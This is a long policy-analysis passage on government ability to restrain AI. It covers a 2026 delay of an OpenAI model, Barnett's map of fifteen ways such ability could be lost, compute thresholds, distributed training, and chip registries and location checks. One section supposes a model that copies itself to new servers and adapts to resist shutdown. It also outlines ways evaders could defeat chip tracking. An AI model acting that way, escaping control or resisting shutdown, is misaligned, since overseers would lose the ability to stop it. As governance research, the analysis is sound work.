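While Anthropic was negotiating, the government delayed a second model without issuing an order. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied on 26 June but said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default.

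CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced a general release for 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given the go-ahead. A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted". The official pointed to the president's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing of AI models.

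OpenAI's delay was much less disruptive than the Anthropic order because it lasted about two weeks and came before any customer depended on the model. The delay was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the executive order. The arrangement relied on companies telling the government about new models, and partly on the threat of a legal power that no court had examined.

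### Cases where the order would have failed

The June order applied to a finished model that an American company ran on servers under its control. If Anthropic had instead published the model's weights, no order to the company could have recalled the copies. The government's legal power would also have been doubtful, because the regulations exempt software that its maker has already published widely. The government could still have pressed American data centres that hosted the model. That would have had some effect because, as Stamos notes, the largest open models need more than ordinary home hardware, but it would not have affected hosts abroad.

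If Anthropic had kept the model for its own research, the government might not have known there was a problem. Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it. An export order would also have been a poor fit, since it would have barred foreign employees from the model but left their American colleagues free to use it. Rozenshtein notes that such an order could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. With an internal model, the government would thus lack a known target, evidence and probably legal power, even though the company could switch the model off in minutes.

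A training run would be even harder to stop with export controls. There is no export to license until the developer lets a foreign person have the model or the technology behind it. Testers would also have no finished model to examine. The developer could agree to halt the run at once. Otherwise, officials would need authority over domestic training and some grounds for thinking that the unfinished model would be dangerous.

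Orders to American companies have little effect on foreign developers. During the week of the ban and the days after, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Krikorian thought that neither release proved the Chinese companies had matched Mythos, but that both showed such abilities were spreading. He also cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, did so in three. Ten attempts are too few for a precise ranking, but they suggest that Anthropic's lead over competitors was modest. If companies in several countries could create the same danger, the US government would lack legal power over some of them, and it would struggle to justify a long halt at home without assurance about what rivals were doing.

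Finally, a company could challenge such an order in court. Anthropic complied instead of suing, although it was already fighting the Pentagon over a separate decision to label it a supply chain risk. It was also preparing to go public, which Stamos thought made another legal fight unattractive. A company that sued would probably have to keep its model offline until a judge suspended the order.

The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the general statute on judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger would have to show something more basic, such as that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, made that argument in a suit on 23 June but dropped the case after the government lifted the controls. If a judge accepted that online use is not an export, the department could not defend the order with better evidence about the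 model. The department would also lose the same power over every other model that companies serve online, until Congress passed something like the remote-access bill.

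## How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

The June order worked on a finished model that one company ran on its own servers. Restraining AI development as a whole would be harder, and in *The Closing Window* Barnett asks whether governments will still be able to do it if they decide to some years from now. Because the answer depends on what they would have to put in place, Barnett starts from one particular regime, taken from a draft treaty by Barnett and other MIRI researchers.

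### The regime at stake

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit is strict by present standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It was set low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

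Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition searches for existing chips, tracks new ones from the factory, and sends inspectors to check that chips in monitored sites are running permitted models and not training forbidden ones. It also outlaws research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade the rules, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Member states verify one another's compliance.

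The parts of such an agreement depend on each other. If the coalition capped computation but did not restrict research, developers would reach the same capabilities with less computation. If only some countries joined, the rest would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone, and that a US–Chinese deal without worldwide enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years.

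The regime exists to keep out what Barnett calls catastrophically dangerous models. These include any model that could cause a catastrophe, any that could substantially help develop such a model, and any that somebody could modify into either kind. A system that is harmless in conversation but very good at AI research would therefore count.

### Fifteen ways to lose it

Barnett describes 15 developments that could make the regime unworkable, and judges five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

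| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Cheating the monitors |
| Erosion of the threshold | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer inference | Training spread over many sites; failure of research limits | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and spread by itself | | |
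| Politics | | Social dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of verification; weak deterrence |

Everything in the "almost impossible" column involves information, either a method people have learned or a file they can copy. Changes involving chips and political attitudes are hard to reverse, but a determined government could at least try.

The risk from hidden chips depends on their absolute number, because smugglers and small buyers could accumulate enough for a forbidden training run even if most AI computing power stayed in a few large data centres. Governments may also hide chips. A state that expects a worldwide ban has a reason to stockpile them beforehand, and a state with chips in secret military sites may refuse to declare them. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips.

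Owners of monitored chips might also find ways to deceive the monitors, or rivals might merely suspect that they had. States could then cut power to the chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. They could do this at any time, but it would also end the ordinary use of AI on those chips.

### How a compute threshold wears out

A threshold limits computation, but governments care about ability, and developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability. If a model takes C operations to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes C ÷ gᵗ. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would, after three years, take:

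- at 3 times a year, 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴
- at 60 times a year, 10²⁶ ÷ 216,000, or about 4.6 × 10²⁰

The draft treaty bans training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more. In the slow case, the model would still be nearly four times over that limit. In the fast case, it would be so far under that its developer would need no approval. The largest cluster anyone could own without monitoring, 16 H100s, would need more than seven years at full speed for the slow-case run and about eight hours for the fast-case run.

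The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Aaron Scher analyzed models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, Scher fitted a trend over time to the models that set new lows in the computation used to reach it. A subjectively weighted average of the slopes gives 60, but the median slope gives 16. Scher expects about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The top of Barnett's range is therefore well above Scher's own central forecast.

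The figure of 3 comes from data covering 2012 to 2023 and leaves out post-training. Anson Ho, the first author of that study, now guesses about 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Published estimates range from 1.1 to 300, and Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". At 10 times a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ training operations today would fall below the treaty's ban threshold after two years.

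These rates may not continue under a ban. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for a measured 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, new algorithms explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from a few innovations that save more compute the larger the training run, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that is right, developers who could not run larger training jobs would also lose much of the efficiency gain, and the threshold would stay effective for longer. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found that efficiency improved only 1.6-fold a year in a contest to train a small model quickly on fixed data. At that rate, it would take almost ten years before the same model could be trained with less compute than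 the ban's threshold.

The evidence for this is thin, though. Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at up to 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated to 10²³. Ho notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data. Developers could still improve their data under a ban on large runs.

AI systems that do AI research could make the threshold obsolete much faster. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled AI progress with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. Progress kept accelerating by itself in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out the need for chips to run experiments and training, which could hold back this acceleration. If it doesn't, the threshold could fail even if a government capped hardware perfectly.

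Legislators can lower a compute threshold as it becomes less effective, but they then have to monitor smaller clusters. If the threshold fell far enough, they would have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it should not be done.

Another option is to limit something closer to ability, such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies compare their models by this measure. A limit on perplexity would not loosen when algorithms became more efficient, because a more efficient developer would reach the limit with fewer chips. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), prefers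 a perplexity limit to a compute limit for roughly this reason.

Even so, a limit on perplexity would also become less effective over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 models with public weights. Among models with equal perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, mainly because of better post-training. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' private models, which is far from certain. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

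### Training spread over distant sites

Compute rules also assume that a large training run needs a large building, which satellite images and electricity records can reveal. Newer methods weaken that assumption by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results, so the sites can use connections much slower than those inside a data centre.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest collaborative training run of its kind at the time. Participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they pleased, and it performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar scale. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts the run at 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is about half the treaty's limit and far below what frontier models use.

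Rahman, who also works at MIRI, then simulated a well-funded developer trying to exceed legal thresholds using only sites too small to require registration. The developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold, at a cost ranging from under $2 million for the treaty's limit to billions of dollars for 10²⁶, the level in California's law. The simulation extrapolates a long way from small experiments, so Rahman trusts the general finding more than the figures at the top of the range.

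This is a problem for the draft treaty, whose 16-chip limit was meant to prevent such evasion. Rahman proposes also limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would raise the cost of an illegal run at 10²⁵ operations by about half. Tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites are familiar countermeasures that are more effective. An evader with hundreds of sites has to employ many people, any of whom could report the operation.

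Opinions outside MIRI differ about how soon this matters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such training is growing about twentyfold a year and is feasible at frontier scale, but that its developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. Large companies may also link distant data centres, but Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that they will build multi-gigawatt single sites first, which inspectors could easily find.

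*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also cites a more thorough sceptic, Mueller, who regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and concludes that governing it would require controlling the whole computing infrastructure. That conclusion seems too strong while frontier training still needs scarce, expensive chips, but it becomes more plausible as the computation required falls, because developers would have fewer chips to hide.

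### After a dangerous model exists

A developer that has trained a dangerous model may be willing to delete it but unable to prove that it has, because ordinary training leaves so many copies. Even a tamper-proof log of every copying operation would not prove deletion, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a model by measuring the physical side effects of a chip's work. The developer is best placed to do this because the hardware is in its own building.

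This affects honest states too. Once rivals know that a country has trained such a model, its government cannot end their suspicion by destroying it, and they may keep or build their own. Barnett would have the authorities at least monitor the developer's inference and watch for leaks, but someone might have copied the model before the monitoring began.

At that stage, a ban on large training runs is no longer enough. The authorities have to control every cluster that can run the model, which may take only a few chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that operators can split the work of running a model across many sites that are each too small to attract attention but together could rival a frontier company's computing power.

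Releasing a model's weights makes it even harder to restrain. If a developer shares them with a limited group, the authorities might still stop them from spreading, though they could never be sure they had. If thousands of people have downloaded them and the model runs on clusters too small to monitor, restricting its use becomes effectively impossible.

In the extreme case, a model could obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. Barnett cites a report from the research organisation RAND on the available responses, which include setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, and shutting down the global internet. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding. A model with this ability might be weak at everything else, in which case it could spread widely without doing large-scale harm.

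### Dependence and politics

A government might keep every technical means of halting AI and still find a halt too unpopular to order. Companies, armies and households may come to rely on AI, and investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Some people will value AI companions or expect medical breakthroughs. A halt would then cause immediate, visible losses, while its benefit would be the absence of a disaster, which is harder to see.

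This pathway is slower than the others, and current evidence points partly against it. In the September poll described earlier, more Americans wanted a pause than continued development. Job losses or AI-assisted crime could increase support for a pause. Dependence on existing models is also a weaker obstacle than it seems, because the draft treaty would let people keep using them. It becomes a strong obstacle if the authorities have to switch off inference, which is another reason Barnett wants restraint before a dangerous model exists.

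AI companies may use their growing wealth to lobby against limits, though the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want the means to slow down. States may refuse to let rivals inspect them, or may be unwilling to punish violations. Barnett rates these three problems reversible, and they could change quickly if leaders became frightened enough. Geopolitical change would be harder to undo. An agreement led by the United States and China is plausible because those two countries dominate AI and have many allies. It would be much less plausible if several other countries reached the frontier, or if the two went to war.

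### How one loss leads to another

Barnett also maps which pathways cause or worsen others. Eight of the 15 could lead directly to the development of a dangerous model, and the same number make states more likely to refuse verification. Untracked chips, for example, give an evader more hardware to spread a training run across, and better algorithms let the evader do more with each chip. A state that suspects its rival of hiding chips has less reason to admit inspectors, and hidden chips are harder to find without inspections.

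The most serious feedback loop involves AI research. Better algorithms could let someone train a model that is good at AI research. Limits on research rely on tracking a small population of human experts, probably in the thousands or tens of thousands, through measures such as regular interviews. Regulators could not interview a model doing research on a hidden cluster. The limits would fail, algorithms would improve faster, and the threshold would become ineffective sooner.

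These links affect how urgent preparation is because they make it harder to handle the risks one at a time. A government that deals with chips but neglects research may find its chip controls largely ineffective within a few years. The map shows only which links Barnett believes exist, not how strong or likely each one is.

### The argument for acting early

Barnett's case for preparing now comes down to four claims:

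1. Governments may one day have good reason to restrain AI, so the ability to do it is valuable.
2. Some developments would destroy that ability permanently.
3. Nobody can tell in advance when one of them will pass the point of no return.
4. Governments should therefore act early, while the necessary steps are still fairly cheap.

Even a small chance of needing the ability to restrain AI can justify a modest effort to keep it. How much that ability is worth depends on how long the restraint would last once imposed. At Ho's rate, a ban at 10²⁴ operations would hold for about two years against a model that takes 10²⁶ today. Barnett accepts that restraint for more than a few months would probably require limits on research. Democracies have less precedent for such limits than for any other part of the regime, and the public is likely to have the least sympathy for them. A government that prepared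 everything except research limits would gain a delay, which could still be useful if it had a plan for the time.

The claim about permanent losses is convincing for published methods and downloaded weights. It is weaker for hardware and politics, as Barnett's own ratings show. Many of the 15 developments would make restraint harder long before they made it impossible. A government with twice as many hidden chips to find, for example, would have a harder job but might still succeed. On this view, restraint becomes less useful as an option gradually, with a few sudden drops, and starting late would make it harder but not pointless.

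Barnett observes that nobody knows how much hardware proliferation is too much, how to predict a model's abilities before training, or how to measure whether a model could drive AI research alone. Officials could still track partial signals, such as chip sales, the falling cost of reaching a given ability, or the perplexity figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would by itself resolve 45% of the uncertainty about a self-sustaining acceleration. With better measurement, governments could therefore estimate how fast the option to restrain AI is losing value, even if they never identified the last safe moment to act.

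Not knowing when the point of no return falls also doesn't by itself favour early action, because the point could be decades away or already past. Under Barnett's broad definition, it may plausibly have passed, since AI companies already report that their models speed up the companies' own research. The case for acting early therefore depends on the claim that early steps take little money or effort.

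This reasoning is the part of the case most open to criticism, because it would have justified restrictions in 2015 and will justify them in 2035. There is always some uncertainty about where the danger lies, and always something that might soon become irreversible. Barnett has two partial answers. First, the evidence in *The Closing Window* is specific to the present, when chips are spreading to more countries, distributed training is improving, and companies are trying to automate AI research. If those trends stopped, much of the urgency would disappear. Second, the recommendations fall short of a halt: track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop monitoring technology, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin talks with China.

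The objection is stronger against Scher and colleagues, who start from the same uncertainty and conclude that states should stop frontier development now. If not knowing where the danger begins is reason enough to stop, it will remain so until someone can show that going further is safe. They accept that consequence, and would lift the ban only after years of success in alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Readers who don't share their estimate of the danger can accept the case for preparing but reject the case for stopping, because preparing and stopping require very different sacrifices.

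Barnett says the preparations would impose relatively small costs but does not estimate them. Reporting rules would probably be cheap. Two of the more detailed proposals might not be: steering small buyers towards renting chips in the cloud instead of owning them, and requiring new chips to prove their location before they will run.

MIRI, Barnett's employer, wants a halt, and so do Scher and colleagues, who wrote the treaty on which the paper relies. Sceptics can reasonably suspect that the choice of pathways, the broad definition of danger and the range that extends to 60 are all biased towards urgency. But the basic arithmetic does not depend on MIRI. Ho at Epoch AI and Tadepalli at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, also find that efficiency is improving quickly, and Rahman's work exposes a flaw in MIRI's treaty. The affiliation matters more for where the preparations are meant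 to lead. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version of their treaty that starts with transparency and confidence-building and ends with the full ban. A government that wanted only the early stages would need to decide, and probably say publicly, where it intended to stop.

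## Chip registries and location checks

Barnett recommends tracking chips, among other preparations, and the United States is close to requiring some of this tracking by law. In early December 2026, congressional leaders were adding a bill to the annual defence package. The bill would require checks on where exported AI chips end up. Its sponsors want to stop smuggling to China, not to prepare for a halt. Both aims require knowing where the chips are, but a halt would also require much more information.

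### What a registry has to record

Each entry in a chip registry starts at the factory with the chip's model and serial number. The registry then needs the chip's holder and address, and somebody has to update both whenever the chip is sold or moved.

A chip registry also needs rental records, because a developer can train a model on chips it has never owned. In November 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, closed a similar gap. Data centres abroad now need a US licence to supply Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance, as Faisal reported in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026). Processing performance is the measure used in export rules, and 12 million points equals about 2,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Officials can't apply such a rule with only a list of chip owners. Nvidia now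 asks neoclouds, the companies that buy its chips and rent them out, to name their customers before it allocates any chips.

Finally, some chips fail, and without proof of destruction, a smuggler could write off working chips as scrap. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a registry of a million chips would have about 4,500 replacements a year.

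A government could start with a census, a one-time count of all the chips in the country. A census starts going out of date immediately, but it can find chips that were sold before anyone kept records. A running register stays current because holders, or the chips themselves, report each change. Neither is reliable unless somebody checks the entries against the actual hardware. The United States has only parts of this system. BIS's export records show cumulative shipments rather than a site's current holdings, and only a small group of approved foreign data centres have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

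### New chips and chips already sold

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, so records at its plants and a few others could cover nearly all new production. But those records would be reliable only if the manufacturer knew who the real customer was. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports location checks, reports that TSMC is under investigation after some of its chips were found in processors made by Huawei, a Chinese technology company that US rules bar from buying them.

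Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia sells some chips directly, while others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, then a few large distributors, then many small resellers around the world. An American seller is generally not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless it knows, or has deliberately avoided learning, that the reseller plans to divert them.

Estimates of smuggling are rough. Mulligan (2025) estimates in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that tens of thousands of chips are smuggled each year. FDD Action cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At about $31,000 per H100, $1 billion would buy some 32,000 chips, which is within the range Barnett thinks a frontier training run requires. The real number was probably lower because smugglers charge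 a premium.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* puts the value at $2.5 billion. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the men set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment already in China, and one of the men posed as a law firm assistant during an inspection. These are allegations, but they show a weakness in any registry that relies on serial numbers, because an inspector who compared the stickers with the list would have found a match.

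A register that covered only new chips would still become useful quickly. If the world's AI computing power grows tenfold in two years, as the forecasts mentioned earlier suggest, chips made after the register opened would account for about two-thirds of the total after one year and 90% after two. But the untracked 10% would equal all the computing power that existed when the register opened, so a government that wanted to enforce a strict ban would still need the census.

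### Locating a chip by signal delay

The cheapest way to check a register at a distance is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message. The procedure has four steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key, which stays inside it.
2. A landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known address, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number rules out a recorded answer.
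4. The landmark stops the clock and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

In optical fibre a signal travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 km per millisecond. Because it has to go out and back, the chip can be no further away than

distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark, and a reply after one millisecond within 100 km. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur received a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip could not be in mainland China, which is about 1,900 km away at its nearest point. It could still be in Singapore or southern Thailand. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of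 all of them.

A quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away, since a congested network or a roundabout route can also cause delay. An honest operator with a poor connection can therefore look like a smuggler, and a smuggler can use a poor connection as an excuse. Even a well-placed landmark gives only a rough position. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the estimate is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The check also does not show who is using the chip or what for.

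A well-funded evader could get around the location check in several ways. An attacker who extracts a chip's key could install it in a device near the landmark and move the real chip elsewhere. An attacker who takes over a landmark could falsify its measurements. A private radio link could carry the signal faster than fibre, at up to 300,000 km a second, which would extend the 1,000 km limit to 1,500 km. That would not hide a chip in China from the Kuala Lumpur landmark, but it could matter nearer a border. The simplest evasion is to keep the chip offline, and chips in crates or warehouses are normally offline too. A government could treat a prolonged failure to respond as a reason to visit, but only if it had a register showing which chips should be responding.

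Location checks would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to write the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The online magazine AI Frontiers cites research finding that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

### What the tests have found

Engineers have built a rudimentary but working location check for H100 chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a more detailed test of a method that does not rely on the cloud company's account of where a GPU is. The method measures the round-trip time to many landmarks, draws a circle around each one, and rejects any claimed location that falls outside even one circle. One of the 169 landmarks that responded gave a physically impossible result, replying in under a millisecond from a place supposedly far away. The paper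 attributes this to a wrong address in the landmark's registration. The method discarded the result by looking for the location that agreed with the most landmarks. Operators of a real system would therefore have to verify their landmarks as well as their chips.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes to deal with stolen keys by identifying each GPU from small physical differences in its behaviour, which an attacker can't copy out of the chip the way they could copy a key. Tee and Happel's prototype recognised GPUs it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but they tested it on only a small number, and a national system would have to distinguish millions.

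Nvidia runs by far the largest deployment of location checks. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from signal delay and other data. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require non-US neoclouds to use the software, Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what share of its chips the tool covers. The signed identity check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. No outsider has confirmed the company's figures. The deployment shows that the method can run at scale, but it does not show that the method can detect smuggling.

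### Inspections and company statements

Avellar and Grunewald compare ways of checking a chip's location that BIS could put in place within about a year. The table gives their ratings for five. They did not rate the sixth, a company's own certification, which comes from the bill before Congress.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Cheap, frequent and unobtrusive | Cannot see chips that are offline | High |
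| On-site inspection | Inspectors can test the hardware | Slow and costly; staff can stage a fake | High |
| Return of chosen chips at short notice | Forces the holder to produce the chip | Needs secure sites and trained staff abroad | High |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | No travel | Vulnerable to AI-generated video | Medium |
| Review of export documents | Uses existing records | Vulnerable to forgery and shell companies | Low |
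| Company certification | Little work for the government | Relies on the company's honesty | Not rated |

Inspectors can detect missing chips by asking to see a random sample from the register. If an operator has secretly sold 10% of its stock, a check of 20 chips has about an 88% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding a gap. Sampling therefore catches large diversions much more easily than small ones, and it works only if the inspector can tell a real chip from a replica. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that equipment runs and giving holders just 24 to 48 hours to send a chosen chip to a US embassy or consulate.

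Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found signal checks more cost-effective than physical inspections. A summary on CSET's *export controls* page recommends combining signal checks with a small number of visits. That seems right for smuggling, since each method covers the other's main weakness. It would also spare BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology, from inspecting sites worldwide.

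### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives followed six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text unanimously in March 2026. By then the deadlines were longer, as Rehman (2026) shows in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*:

| Provision | May 2025 text | March 2026 committee text |
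|---|---|---|
| Checks on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger chip security features | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring those features | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within two more years |

Rehman, who has no legal training, blames industry pressure for the delays. The one-year limit for checks dates back to at least August 2025, when it appeared in a draft filed with the House Rules Committee (2025).

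The committee's text also lets the Commerce Secretary choose the method. The options in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) are periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips, signal checks, and any other method the Secretary approves. So the Secretary could accept regular paperwork for chips that American companies operate abroad. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them. The nearest thing in the bill to a registry is a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, which the Secretary may keep but does not have to.

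The bill does not require features that limit what a chip can do. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage the group quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring such features.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that when he worked through the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster has an interest in the bill,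 but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account easier to believe. The association has a stronger case that the tracking is untested, at least against determined smugglers.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the bill and two other export measures to the defence package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of chip diversion, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December he acknowledged that smuggling takes place. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed shortly before the hearing to include all three bills.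 As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the final text, so the deadlines and the choice of methods could still change. If Congress keeps the committee's version and the president signs it this month, the checks will become compulsory by December 2027.

### Using an anti-smuggling register for a halt at home

Even a strict version of the act would do little to help the US government halt training inside the United States, because it covers only chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. American developers do much of their frontier training at home, and officials would still have to ask the companies or carry out a census to find those chips. That might not take long for the largest data centres, since their owners are well known and the buildings are hard to hide. Finding the chips would be harder in the many smaller clusters that Rahman's simulated evader relies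 on, and an export register would list none of the domestic ones.

The two purposes also need different degrees of precision. An official looking for smuggled chips needs to know only that a chip is not in a forbidden country, while one enforcing a halt needs to match the chip to a particular building and operator. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes pairing signal checks with a central registry, which would help with the second task. Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips in a building were doing, since a halt on training would let many of them keep running existing models.

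The act would still shorten the lead time for a domestic halt. Chips sold at home have the same kind of built-in keys as those sold abroad, so the firmware would need little change. The landmarks, the serial-number database and the trained inspectors would also be useful. Officials would lack data on domestic chips and the legal power to collect it, because export law does not generally cover a chip that an American company buys and keeps in the country. The foreign records would be directly useful for a worldwide halt, which is partly why Rehman argues for making them compulsory.

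### Selective Service, a register without a draft

The United States already keeps a register for a drastic measure it may never use, the military draft. Nearly all men aged 18 to 25 must register with the Selective Service System, which costs roughly $30 million a year. The president has had no general power to draft them since 1973, so Congress would have to pass a law first. After that, the agency aims to deliver the first conscripts within 193 days and 100,000 within 210.

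A register of names doesn't make a draft quick. Most of those six months would go on other work, such as opening offices, calling up the volunteers who sit on local boards, holding a lottery, examining conscripts and hearing claims for exemption. A chip registry would have the same limits, because a ban would still have to wait for a law, inspectors and working procedures.

Selective Service also shows how a register goes out of date when it relies on the people listed to update it. Men are supposed to report every change of address, but many don't. In 1982 congressional auditors estimated that 20% to 40% of the addresses were out of date. Bernard Rostker, who had directed the agency when registration resumed in 1980, told a national commission in 2019 that the system was "less than useless" because its list was neither complete nor accurate. He had reason to doubt that a standing list was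 necessary, because in the summer of 1980 the government had registered most men born in 1960 and 1961 within a few weeks by having them fill in cards at post offices.

That shortcut would not work for chips. Most men in 1980 had little reason to hide and could not be in two places at once, but an owner facing a ban on large clusters might hide some chips and put replicas in their place. A census held in a crisis would be least reliable for the owners the government most needed to check, so the case for registering in advance is stronger for chips than for men.

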